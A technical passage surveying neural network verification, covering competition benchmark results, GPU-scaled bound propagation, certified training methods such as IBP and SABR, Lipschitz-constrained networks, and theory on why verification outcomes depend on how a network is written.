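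The ResNet benchmarks consist of deliberately difficult cases. ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcut connections that skip some layers, and the ones used here have 17 or 19 convolutional layers. For CIFAR-100, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that plain CROWN could already verify. They kept some with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to check for unsound tools. They filtered TinyImageNet in a similar way. As one would expect after such filtering, SuperSimple proved nothing on either benchmark. α,β-CROWN settled 80% of the CIFAR-100 problems, and would probably have settled a higher share of a random sample of test images. However, the team had used CROWN in training the CIFAR-100 networks, so the results may not carry over to ordinary ResNets.

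Kaulen chose problems by difficulty too. For each of his six networks, he took ten images, three of which α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 problems, 27 of them with proofs, under an average limit of six minutes. Future tools can try to improve on this result, but it is a poor guide to the typical image, since only 5% of the 60,000 original queries timed out.

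The fully connected classifiers, with seven layers of 250 neurons, are much smaller than VGG-16. Attacks quickly found counterexamples for most of the problems. Of the 53 problems without a known counterexample, α,β-CROWN proved 25 and ran out of time on 28. The timeouts are partly due to the 30-second limit, which the benchmark's designers chose to reward speed. They also included networks with ordinary training, which are usually the hardest to certify.

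No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties, but at least 36 of them are false, so at most nine proofs were possible. The traffic-sign networks restrict most weights and activations to −1 or +1, which saves memory and energy on small devices but replaces the ReLU with a step function. The regions allow each pixel to change by between 1 and 15 brightness levels out of 255.

Problems that are hard in theory are not always hard at the sizes used in competitions. The 3-SAT formulas in the SAT ReLU benchmark have up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 of them within time limits that averaged 100 seconds.

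### GPU memory and very large networks

GPUs let a verifier bound many open cases at once. The auto_LiRPA library, which α,β-CROWN uses to compute bounds, can process hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain. Memory then becomes the bottleneck, because standard versions of CROWN keep all the network's weights and the coefficients from back-substitution on a single GPU. The weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons alone take about 4 gigabytes.

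Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of sharing the work between two GPUs. Splitting both the weights and the coefficients cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but it caused the loose bounds on deeper networks described above. The other method split only the weights and reassembled each layer's matrix just before using it. This left every bound unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. With it, they completed a proof for the larger CIFAR-100 ResNet. During branch and bound, however, most of the memory went to α-CROWN's adjustable slopes, which neither method was designed to reduce.

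Singh and colleagues' Scepter instead exploits patterns in the coefficients. For example, a convolution might compute five outputs from a row of seven inputs, with each output using three neighbouring inputs and the same three weights. The full coefficient matrix has 35 entries, but only 15 can be nonzero, and these contain just three different numbers. Back-substitution gradually destroys these patterns. Passing through a ReLU layer removes the repetition, because every neuron has its own slope. For a 32-by-32 grid of neurons, this alone multiplies the storage by 1,024. Passing through another convolution widens the window of inputs that each output depends on.

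Which entries are zero or repeated depends on the architecture, not on the weights or the input region. Earlier programs recompute these patterns during every analysis, and the GPU often has to wait while the CPU determines what to multiply next. Scepter computes them once for each architecture and generates code that it can reuse for other weights and regions. On networks that both programs could complete, it ran DeepPoly 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA and 6.6 times as fast as GPUPoly, another GPU implementation.

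Scepter completed the DeepPoly analysis on VGG-16, the network of 13.6 million neurons mentioned earlier, and on ResNet50, which has 2.94 million. The largest network that any other DeepPoly program in the comparison completed was a ResNet34 with about 968,000 neurons. For ResNet50 and VGG-16, Singh and colleagues emphasise that the analysis finishes. They prove that, in exact arithmetic, Scepter computes the same bounds as the general program, so if DeepPoly is too loose to certify an image at some radius, Scepter is too.

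Speed can still lead to new proofs when the verifier uses it to split the input region into more pieces. Singh and colleagues ran the same input-splitting search on the LSNC-ReLU problems with Scepter and with auto_LiRPA, allowing 25 seconds per problem. Scepter examined a median of 6.27 million subregions per second and settled all 80 problems, while auto_LiRPA settled 12. The 68 additional proofs all concern the network with 275 parameters. In the same comparison on another benchmark of small control networks, Scepter gained only one extra proof.

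### Vision transformers

The tools left more problems unsettled on the competition's vision transformers than on any other benchmark, even though these networks have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16. Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU layer because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each operation needs its own relaxation, and the errors combine.

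The α,β-CROWN team had already simplified the models to make verification feasible. One has two layers and the other three, each with three attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation). The team also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales values using statistics of the current input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed statistics after training. Both models had some form of adversarial training and classify about 60% and 62% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each problem allows every pixel value to change by at most 1/255, a single brightness level.

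The team removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example. Of the 200 that remained, α,β-CROWN verified 123, Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20.

ACT reported all 200 as proved, the top score on this benchmark, but there are good reasons to doubt that result. On the CIFAR-100 ResNets, ACT proved only 35 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 127, and the organisers penalised ACT for ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. They reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The designers of this benchmark removed every image with a known counterexample, so a false proof is unlikely to be caught. Ladner and colleagues themselves warn that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers. The 123 proofs from α,β-CROWN are therefore a safer measure of what current tools can do.

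### Language models

Some results that mention language models cover only a small network attached to one. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence and took the smallest box containing the resulting lists. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and refuting 662. A proof guarantees the classifier's answer for every point in the box, but a new rewording could still fall outside it, because the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

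Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified parts of a language model itself. To understand such models, researchers often train a simpler stand-in for part of the computation, with neurons that respond to recognisable concepts. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's internal values at some layer, and a transcoder imitates one of its feedforward blocks. Explanations based on a stand-in are reliable only if it matches what it replaces, including on inputs designed to mislead it.

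For each layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Ladner and Althoff proceeded as follows:

1. Replace words in a sentence with synonyms, run the model on the results and record the internal values at that layer.
2. Enclose the recorded values in a continuous region.
3. Build a network that computes the difference between the original component and its stand-in.
4. Use a verifier to find a bound δ that no coordinate of the difference exceeds anywhere in the region, and use an attack to find out how large the difference can actually get.

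At layer 1, the verifier proved a typical bound below 1 for the sparse autoencoder, which is still substantial because synonyms change the model's own internal values by similar amounts. The gap grew in later layers. Loose bounds can't be the whole explanation, because the differences the attacks found grew too. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with a loss based on verified bounds reduced the proven gap by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 features most active on the original sentence were guaranteed to remain among the most active.

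These proofs apply to one layer at a time. The region in step 2 comes from observed values, and there is no proof that every synonym substitution produces values inside it. Ladner and Althoff chose this approach because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. Existing methods can enclose the output of an attention layer, but the enclosures often become too loose to be useful after several layers.

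They propose closing the gap by verifying the model block by block. Each block would have its own input box, and the verifier would have to show that every possible output of a block lies within the next block's box. If every check succeeded, the separate proofs would combine into a proof for the whole model. So far the checks have failed. At layer 6, for example, the box was about five times too small.

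GPT-2 is often not robust to synonyms, so better verifiers alone would not be enough to prove that it is. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's next-word prediction in 21% of the cases that Ladner and Althoff tested. For those sentences, a complete verifier would correctly return a counterexample.

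## Training for verification, and the comparison with Lipschitz-constrained networks

A stronger verifier can't prove a false property, and it may run out of time on a true one if nobody considered verification when training the network. Developers who control the training can make certificates easier to obtain. Certified training does this by including a verifier's bound in the training loss. The alternative is to build the network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1 from the start.

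### Why ordinary training is not enough

Ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training images. It does not discourage large weights that cancel each other out, or neurons that switch on or off when an image changes slightly, although both loosen a verifier's bounds. Li and colleagues observe that verifiers either take a long time on such networks or return trivial bounds.

Adversarial training, which trains on the worst inputs an attack can find near each image, makes a network harder to fool but not necessarily easier to certify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tested seven-layer convolutional networks trained this way, most of them taken ready-made from a public library. On CIFAR-10 at a max-norm radius of 2/255, the network classified 72.4% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a strong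 standard attack. Yet α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten images when given 1,000 seconds for each. It also verified none of ten at 8/255, at two radii on MNIST and on TinyImageNet. Ten images are a small sample, but zero out of ten in all five settings is unlikely to be chance.

A variant of the running network shows how a robust network can still be hard to verify:

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + t·x2) − ReLU(x1 − t·x2).

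With t = 1 this is the original network. For every t between 0 and 1, the true minimum on region A is 0.5 and the true maximum on region B is −1.5, but box propagation gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 2t on A and an upper bound of −1.5 + 2t on B. It fails on both regions at t = 1 and certifies all three regions once t is below 0.25. Reducing t makes the network easier to verify on these regions but no more robust. The drawback is that the output depends less on x2, and at t = 0 it doesn't depend on x2 at all.

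### The interval loss

For an image with label y, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + Σ exp(−m_i)), where m_i is the margin over rival class i and the sum runs over all rivals. Certified training replaces each margin with a lower bound g_i that holds throughout the region:

L_box = log(1 + Σ exp(−g_i)).

This loss is never below the true worst-case loss in the region. Mirman and colleagues introduced training of this kind in 2018 with DiffAI, which can take its bounds from boxes or zonotopes. In the same year, Gowal and colleagues showed that plain boxes work well with a careful training schedule. Their method is called interval bound propagation, or IBP. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the calculation, which goes as follows for each training image:

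1. Propagate the box of half-width ε around the image through the network. At a linear layer, a box with centre c and half-width r becomes one with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
2. At the output, compute g_i for every rival and insert these bounds into the loss.
3. Differentiate the loss with respect to the weights and take a gradient step, as in ordinary training.

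On region A of the running network, the ordinary loss at the centre is 0.08, the true worst-case loss is 0.47 and the interval loss is 1.70. Gradient descent on the interval loss would reduce t, although t has no effect on the true worst case.

Early in training the boxes are so loose that this loss is hard to optimise. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε gradually from zero over hundreds of passes through the data, and mixed in the ordinary loss with a weight κ that fell from 1 to 0. Better initialisation and regularisation have since shortened the schedule. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues trained for one pass with ε at zero, raised ε over the next 120, and stopped after 240. Later researchers often dropped the κ schedule, which Kaulen and colleagues consider a mistake. In their tuning experiments, IBP did better with more time on the ordinary loss.

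### Mixing boxes with adversarial training

Training on boxes alone tends to restrict the network too much, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy). More recent methods combine the interval loss, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, with the loss under an attack, which is a lower bound.

SABR first finds an adversarial point, then propagates a small box around it instead of the whole region. The small box has half-width τ·ε, with τ between 0 and 1, and SABR shifts the box if necessary to keep it inside the region. On region A, the worst point is (1, 0). With τ = 0.2, the small box is centred at (0.8, 0), and propagating it gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin. Propagating the full box gives a lower bound of −1.5, while the true minimum is 0.5.

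MTL-IBP computes both losses and takes a weighted average:

L = α·L_box + (1 − α)·L_adv,

where L_adv is the cross-entropy loss at the adversarial point. A small α is often enough. In the method of Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT, which has the same structure, the best α they found for CIFAR-10 was 0.01 at radius 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. AD-CERT replaces L_adv with a comparison between two networks. An adversarially trained teacher classifies the original image, and the network in training has to give similar class probabilities on the attacked one. When Melis and colleagues lowered α on TinyImageNet, clean accuracy kept rising. Certified accuracy rose at first too, then fell sharply.

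Neither SABR's loss nor MTL-IBP's is a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss. The certificates are still sound because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Networks trained with DeepZ or CROWN bounds have often had lower certified accuracy than networks trained with box bounds, even though DeepZ and CROWN bounds are tighter and therefore closer to the true worst case. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to two other properties of the bounds, continuity and sensitivity.

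A bound is discontinuous if a tiny change in the weights can make it jump. CROWN's bounds are discontinuous because the slope of each ReLU's lower line switches between 0 and 1. The two slopes tie on region A, so lowering both neurons' biases very slightly gives an upper bound on m of about 2.5, while raising them very slightly gives about 4.5. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect the jump, so gradient descent can't account for it. In experiments on a five-layer MNIST network, CROWN had more discontinuities than the other relaxations.

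Sensitivity is how sharply the bound changes with small changes in the weights, even without a jump. DeepZ's slope u/(u − l) is continuous, but u and l depend on the weights of all earlier layers, and deeper networks multiply many such fractions. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* reports that DeepZ was highly sensitive from very early in training. Box bounds are continuous and need only weighted sums and ReLUs, so they are easier to optimize with gradient descent.

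Box training also changes the network so that boxes lose less precision, as reducing t does in the example. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that training with other relaxations doesn't have this effect.

The paradox seems to be about optimisation, because tight bounds can work well when the loss is easier to optimise. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) adds random Gaussian noise to the current weights and averages the loss over the results, which turns sudden jumps into gradual slopes. One variant estimates the direction of improvement from loss values alone, so it works even with bounds that have no usable gradient. The other uses gradients and is much faster. With smoothing, tight relaxations beat the leading methods of the time in many settings on the same network architecture.

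Kaulen and colleagues also found that training with boxes alone is not always best. CROWN-IBP uses boxes for the hidden layers and CROWN for the final bound, then shifts towards boxes as training proceeds. After careful tuning, it certified 60.9% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, against 56.0% for IBP, and the best settings kept some weight on the CROWN bound until the end of training. At 8/255, the best settings switched almost entirely to boxes, and IBP did slightly better than CROWN-IBP.

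### Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

A Lipschitz-constrained network can be certified with one ordinary run, without passing a region through it. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the certified radius in the Euclidean norm is the margin divided by √2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why a large margin doesn't ensure robustness without such a limit. For one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but that margin fell to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-constrained network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

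Dividing the running network's output by 2 gives it a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1 without changing any label. The output is already a margin between two classes, so the √2 isn't needed. At the centres of A and B, the certified radii are 1.25 and 1.75, which are exactly the distances to the nearest change of label. At the centre of C, where the function is flat, the certified radius is again 1.25, but the true distance to a change of label is about 3.89.

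To avoid wasting the guarantee in this way, designers want layers that preserve distances as far as possible. An orthogonal matrix, one with WᵀW = I, preserves all Euclidean distances, so a product of orthogonal layers has a norm of exactly 1. ReLU does not preserve all distances, because it sends every negative number to 0, so many of these networks instead sort small groups of values or take absolute values.

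Brau and colleagues divide the ways of obtaining orthogonal layers into three families:

- **Penalties.** Parseval Networks add a term proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss. This brings the weights close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee it.
- **Formulas.** The network stores an unrestricted matrix θ and computes an orthogonal one from it. For example, A = θ − θᵀ satisfies Aᵀ = −A, so exp(A)ᵀexp(A) = exp(−A)exp(A) = I, and exp(A) is orthogonal whatever θ is. BRONet (2025) uses reflections instead, which also preserve length.
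- **Constrained optimisation.** The optimiser starts with orthogonal matrices and moves only to other orthogonal matrices.

Some related layers, such as AOL, guarantee a norm of at most 1 without being exactly orthogonal.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal. Several methods, including BRONet, convert each image to frequencies, where a convolution becomes a set of separate small matrices that can each be made orthogonal. These conversions add computation to every layer, even after training.

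*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses constrained optimisation and removes convolutions. Each update multiplies an orthogonal matrix by the exponential of a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. Because A is small, a few terms of the exponential's series are usually enough. Once per pass through the data, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, LipNeXt moves some channels one position up, down, left or right. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel with wraparound edges, a convolution preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

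Making the Lipschitz constant L small doesn't by itself make the margins large, so the training loss has to reward them. GloRo (2021) does this by adding an artificial class whose score is the highest rival class's score plus √2·L·ε. The top class outscores this artificial class exactly when its margin exceeds √2·L·ε, which is when the image is certified at radius ε. Ordinary cross-entropy training on the enlarged set of classes then rewards certification directly. GloRo estimates the layers' norms during training instead of fixing them at 1. Among later losses, EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, focuses on the closest rival class for each image, and BRONet's loss stops rewarding margins that are already more than large enough.

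### Results in the max norm

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in percent. The first four rows come from Kaulen and colleagues' tuning and use whichever of their two listed settings has the higher certified accuracy. The last two rows come from Melis and colleagues. SortNet is a network of sorting operations with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the max norm, so it allows a direct comparison between the two approaches.

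| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

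On CIFAR-10, SortNet's certified accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than the best ReLU network's at 8/255, but about 8 points lower at 2/255. On TinyImageNet it is about 12 points lower. The networks also differ in architecture and training, so these gaps can't be attributed to the Lipschitz constraint alone.

The ReLU methods have improved substantially at the small radii but hardly at all at 8/255, where the original IBP is within half a point of AD-CERT. Differences that small mean little, because MTL-IBP's certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.9 points over three training runs at that radius.

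The absolute figures are probably too high as well. Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by looking at test results, as is common in this field, to keep their numbers comparable. When they chose settings on separate validation images, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and nearly all the results at 8/255 were also worse.

Certifiability still reduces clean accuracy considerably. AD-CERT's adversarially trained teachers reached 88.7% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 73.6% at 8/255, about 9 and 20 points above the certifiable networks. In return, the verifier certified nearly every image that AutoAttack failed on. At 8/255 these shares were 35.8% and 36.7%, so fewer than 1% of the images had neither a certificate nor a successful attack.

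### Results in the Euclidean norm

Researchers usually test Lipschitz-constrained networks on Euclidean balls. Hu and colleagues report the following percentages. The networks in rows marked "extra data" were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset and network | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
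| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet, extra data | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, extra data | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| TinyImageNet, BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| TinyImageNet, LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

Some of LipNeXt's advantage comes from its size. The CIFAR-10 network in the third row has 256 million parameters, while BRONet has 68 million. However, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters still beat BRONet at all three radii, with about the same clean accuracy. AOL remained the best network trained without extra data at 108/255, although its clean accuracy was much lower.

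Extra data raises BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12 points, far more than the difference between BRONet and LipNeXt. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, large gains soon require enormous datasets.

These networks also scale to full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. The largest LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and certifies 41.2% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. BRONet, with only 86 million parameters, certifies 37.6%, or 40.7% with extra data. A second LipNeXt of the same size as the first, trained for a radius of 1, has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. LiResNet, an older Lipschitz network, certified 14.2% at that radius. Melis et al. and Kaulen et al. test set-based training only up to TinyImageNet.

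Transformers remain a problem for the Lipschitz approach because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions of attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Comparing results across norms

Percentages from the two tables are not directly comparable because the regions have different shapes, but a one-sided comparison is possible for CIFAR-10. Its images have 3,072 input values, so a Euclidean ball of radius R contains a max-norm box of radius R/√3,072, or about R/55.4. A Euclidean certificate at 108/255 therefore covers every max-norm change of up to about 1.95/255.

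By this argument, the best LipNeXt in the table certifies at least 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a max-norm radius of 1.95/255, with 92.7% clean accuracy. AD-CERT certifies 65.1% at 2/255, with 79.2% clean accuracy. AD-CERT probably certifies more, although 55.8% is only a lower limit for LipNeXt, because some images may be robust on the smaller box but not on the whole ball. LipNeXt's lead in clean accuracy is large, but it also had the benefit of extra data and 512 million parameters.

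The same conversion does not help at 8/255, because it would require a Euclidean certificate of radius 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 results. In the other direction, a max-norm certificate at 8/255 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 8/255, well short of 36/255.

Chiu and colleagues applied both kinds of certificate to the same network in the Euclidean norm. On their large CIFAR-10 network, SDP-CROWN certified 16 percentage points more images than the product Lipschitz bound, so the Lipschitz margin certificate can fail to certify many robust images even when the network was trained for it.

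### The cost of each certificate

A 1-Lipschitz network's certificate comes from an ordinary prediction, and a box certificate takes only about twice as much computation as the prediction itself. But the high certified accuracies of SABR, MTL-IBP and AD-CERT depend on complete verification.

For every correctly classified image, Melis and colleagues ran an attack first, then boxes, CROWN and α-CROWN, and finally branch and bound, with a total limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On part of an A100 GPU, checking the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took about 73 hours at radius 2/255 (an average of 26 seconds per image) and 10 hours at 8/255 (3.6 seconds per image). TinyImageNet took 43 hours, and MNIST at radius 0.1 took 13 minutes.

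A few difficult images take up much of this time. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,585 hours verifying their best SABR networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Lowering the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 227 hours without changing which networks offered the best trade-offs. They argue that certified training should now aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of relying on ever longer time limits.

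### Hybrids: Lipschitz constants for one region

A hybrid method uses set propagation to find out which neurons can switch within a region, then computes a Lipschitz constant for that region alone. In the running network, let s1 and s2 be 1 when the corresponding neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. The slope of m is then −(s1 + s2) in the x1 direction and −(s1 − s2) in the x2 direction. The local max-norm constant is the largest value of

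|s1 + s2| + |s1 − s2|

for any combination that can occur in the region.

On region A, both neurons can switch. Bounding the two terms separately gives 2 + 1 = 3, so the margin could be as low as 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and the certificate fails. Splitting on the first neuron gives a tighter bound. If s1 = 0, the expression is 2·s2, which is at most 2. If s1 = 1, it is (1 + s2) + (1 − s2) = 2. The local constant is therefore 2, which certifies A with a margin of 0.5.

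LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's method, performs this search exactly with a mixed-integer program. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead applies linear bounds to the slope calculation and can tighten them with branch and bound. A single pass of this method is not guaranteed to give an exact result, but the method can handle much larger networks than LipMIP.

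Training can also use local Lipschitz constants. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) remove the rows and columns of the weight matrices for neurons whose output is constant near the training image, then multiply the norms of the smaller matrices. At the point (0, 2) in the running network, the margin is 0.5 and the second neuron is inactive. The product of the full matrices' Euclidean norms is 2, which certifies a radius of 0.25. Without the second neuron, the product is √2 and the certified radius is 0.35, exactly the distance to the nearest change of label.

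To make more neurons constant, Huang, Zhang and colleagues also put a learned upper limit on each activation, so a neuron can be constant at the top of its range as well as at zero. They reported higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

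## Why general theorems about these certificates are scarce

Developers who train networks for verification choose bounds, schedules and losses largely by experiment, because they have no theorem for predicting which trained networks a verifier can certify. Lipschitz constants have a lot of mathematics behind them, but that alone doesn't show that theory is hard to develop for abstract interpretation and SMT-based verification.

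Soundness is an exception, because the argument that sound rules compose covers every network and every abstract domain. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) proves another general result, about shrinking a network before analysing it. The method merges several neurons into one whose weights are sets, such as intervals. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions on the activation function for the smaller network to cover everything the original can do. With interval weights, ReLU meets these conditions, but a leaky ReLU that outputs x/2 when x is negative does not. In the paper's leaky ReLU example, two hidden neurons receive x and −x, and at x = 1 two of the network's outputs are 0.5 and −0.5. The single merged neuron feeds both outputs through nonnegative weights, so it can't give them opposite signs.

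There are few general theorems about when a sound verifier will succeed or how long it will take. Such theorems are hard to prove because success and running time depend on how a function is written as a network, a certificate covers only one region, and a solver's running time also depends on its search heuristics.

### One function, many networks

A ReLU network can compute the identity function as

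x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

Suppose x ranges over [−1, 1]. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) then both range over [0, 1], so boxes give [−1, 1] for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is exact. DeepZ writes x as e1 and gets 0.5·e1 + 0.25 + 0.25·e2 for ReLU(x) and −0.5·e1 + 0.25 + 0.25·e3 for ReLU(−x). The difference is e1 + 0.25·e2 − 0.25·e3, which ranges over [−1.5, 1.5].

A stack of ten copies, each taking the previous copy's output as its input, still computes x, and boxes are still exact. The zonotope's range grows by a factor of 1.5 per copy and reaches about ±57.7. The product of layer norms doubles with each copy and reaches 1,024, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

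LipSDP does no better here because its constraints allow both neurons in a copy to have slope 1 at once, which would double the input, even though exactly one of them is active whenever x isn't 0. Both neurons in every copy have a range centred on 0, so linear bound propagation gives a good or terrible bound depending on how it breaks ties between lower lines.

| Method | Output bound, one copy | Output bound, ten copies |
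|---|---|---|
| Exact range | ±1 | ±1 |
| Boxes | ±1 | ±1 |
| Zonotopes with DeepZ's rule | ±1.5 | ±57.7 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 on ties | ±1 | ±1 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 on ties | ±2 | ±1,024 |
| Lipschitz product or LipSDP | ±2 | ±1,024 |

Practical Lipschitz bounds have the same problem. The exact Lipschitz constant depends only on the function a network computes, but it is NP-hard to compute. People use upper bounds instead, and these can change when the network is rewritten, even if it still computes the same function.

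On region B of the running network, zonotopes were exact and boxes failed, because the two neurons shared a term that cancelled. So the table doesn't show that boxes are the better domain in general.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a rewriting that swaps the two tie-breaking rules. It replaces ReLU(x) with x + ReLU(−x), which computes the same function. If a verifier uses slope 0 for the lower line of ReLU(−x), its lower line for the whole expression is x, the same line that slope 1 gives for ReLU(x).

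Program analysis has a theory of this. An abstract transformer is complete for a function f, in a different sense from a complete verifier, if enclosing the inputs first never makes the result worse:

α(T_f(X)) = T#_f(α(X)) for every set of inputs X.

Subtraction on boxes fails this test. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have difference 0, but subtraction over the smallest box containing them gives [−1, 1]. *Making Abstract Interpretations Complete* (Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari, 2000) showed how to enlarge a domain until it is complete for a given function. For a neural network, the enlarged domain might need shapes as complicated as the network's true output sets.

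Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Abstract Extensionality* that, for ordinary programs, the result of an analysis unavoidably depends on how the function is written. For every nontrivial abstraction, they can construct two programs that compute the same function but get different analysis results. A theorem that predicts precision must therefore refer to the program or network, not just the function it computes.

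### Making a network harder to verify on purpose

ReluSplitter, the tool behind one of the VNN-COMP benchmarks, turns this dependence into a stress test. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, replace a neuron ReLU(z) by

ReLU(τ + ReLU(s·(z − τ))/s − ReLU(−t·(z − τ))/t),

where s and t are any positive numbers. The two inner terms are the identity example applied to z − τ, so the outer ReLU still receives z. The rewriting that loosened the linear bounds on region B was the case with τ = 3 and s = t = 1. As there, any τ inside the range of z makes both inner neurons unstable.

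A bigger network takes longer to verify anyway, so Li and Nguyen built a control version of each problem. It has the same layout, but the two inner neurons compute ReLU(s·z) and ReLU(t·z) with s + t = 1. These add up to ReLU(z) and switch only where the original neuron does. The new instability accounts for the difference in slowdown between the two versions.

They started with problems that each verifier could solve within one or two minutes, and allowed three times as long for the rewritten versions. The results below are for 41 problems on fully connected MNIST networks. Extra time is a multiple of the original time, after subtracting the control's slowdown.

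| Verifier | Mean extra time | Median extra time | Timeouts on rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 11.5× | 0.02× | 3 |
| nnenum | 5.9× | 3.0× | 1 |
| Marabou | 5.8× | 0.7× | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 5.3× | 0.25× | 0 |

The medians are small because many of the problems were trivial, and the program's fixed startup time made up most of the running time. The means understate the effect on hard problems, since a run that times out is counted as taking only as long as the time limit. Li and Nguyen reran 55 rewritten problems on convolutional networks that had timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT, and only seven became solvable with a limit of 20 minutes.

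The effect was much weaker on the small ACAS Xu networks, where the mean extra time for α,β-CROWN was 6%. The rewriting changed only the first ReLU layer, so the experiments don't show how much a thorough rewriting could slow verification. They do show that the function and the property alone aren't enough to usefully predict verification time.

### What a certificate implies about unseen inputs

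A certificate for one photograph does not apply to the next, whereas Lipschitz constants also appear in theorems about how well a trained network performs on new data.

The best-known example is the spectral margin bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), from *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Suppose the n training examples are independent draws from some source, and no input is longer than B in the Euclidean norm. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a small term for bad luck in the draw, the bound is, with high probability and for every γ > 0,

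error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + R·B/(γ·√n).

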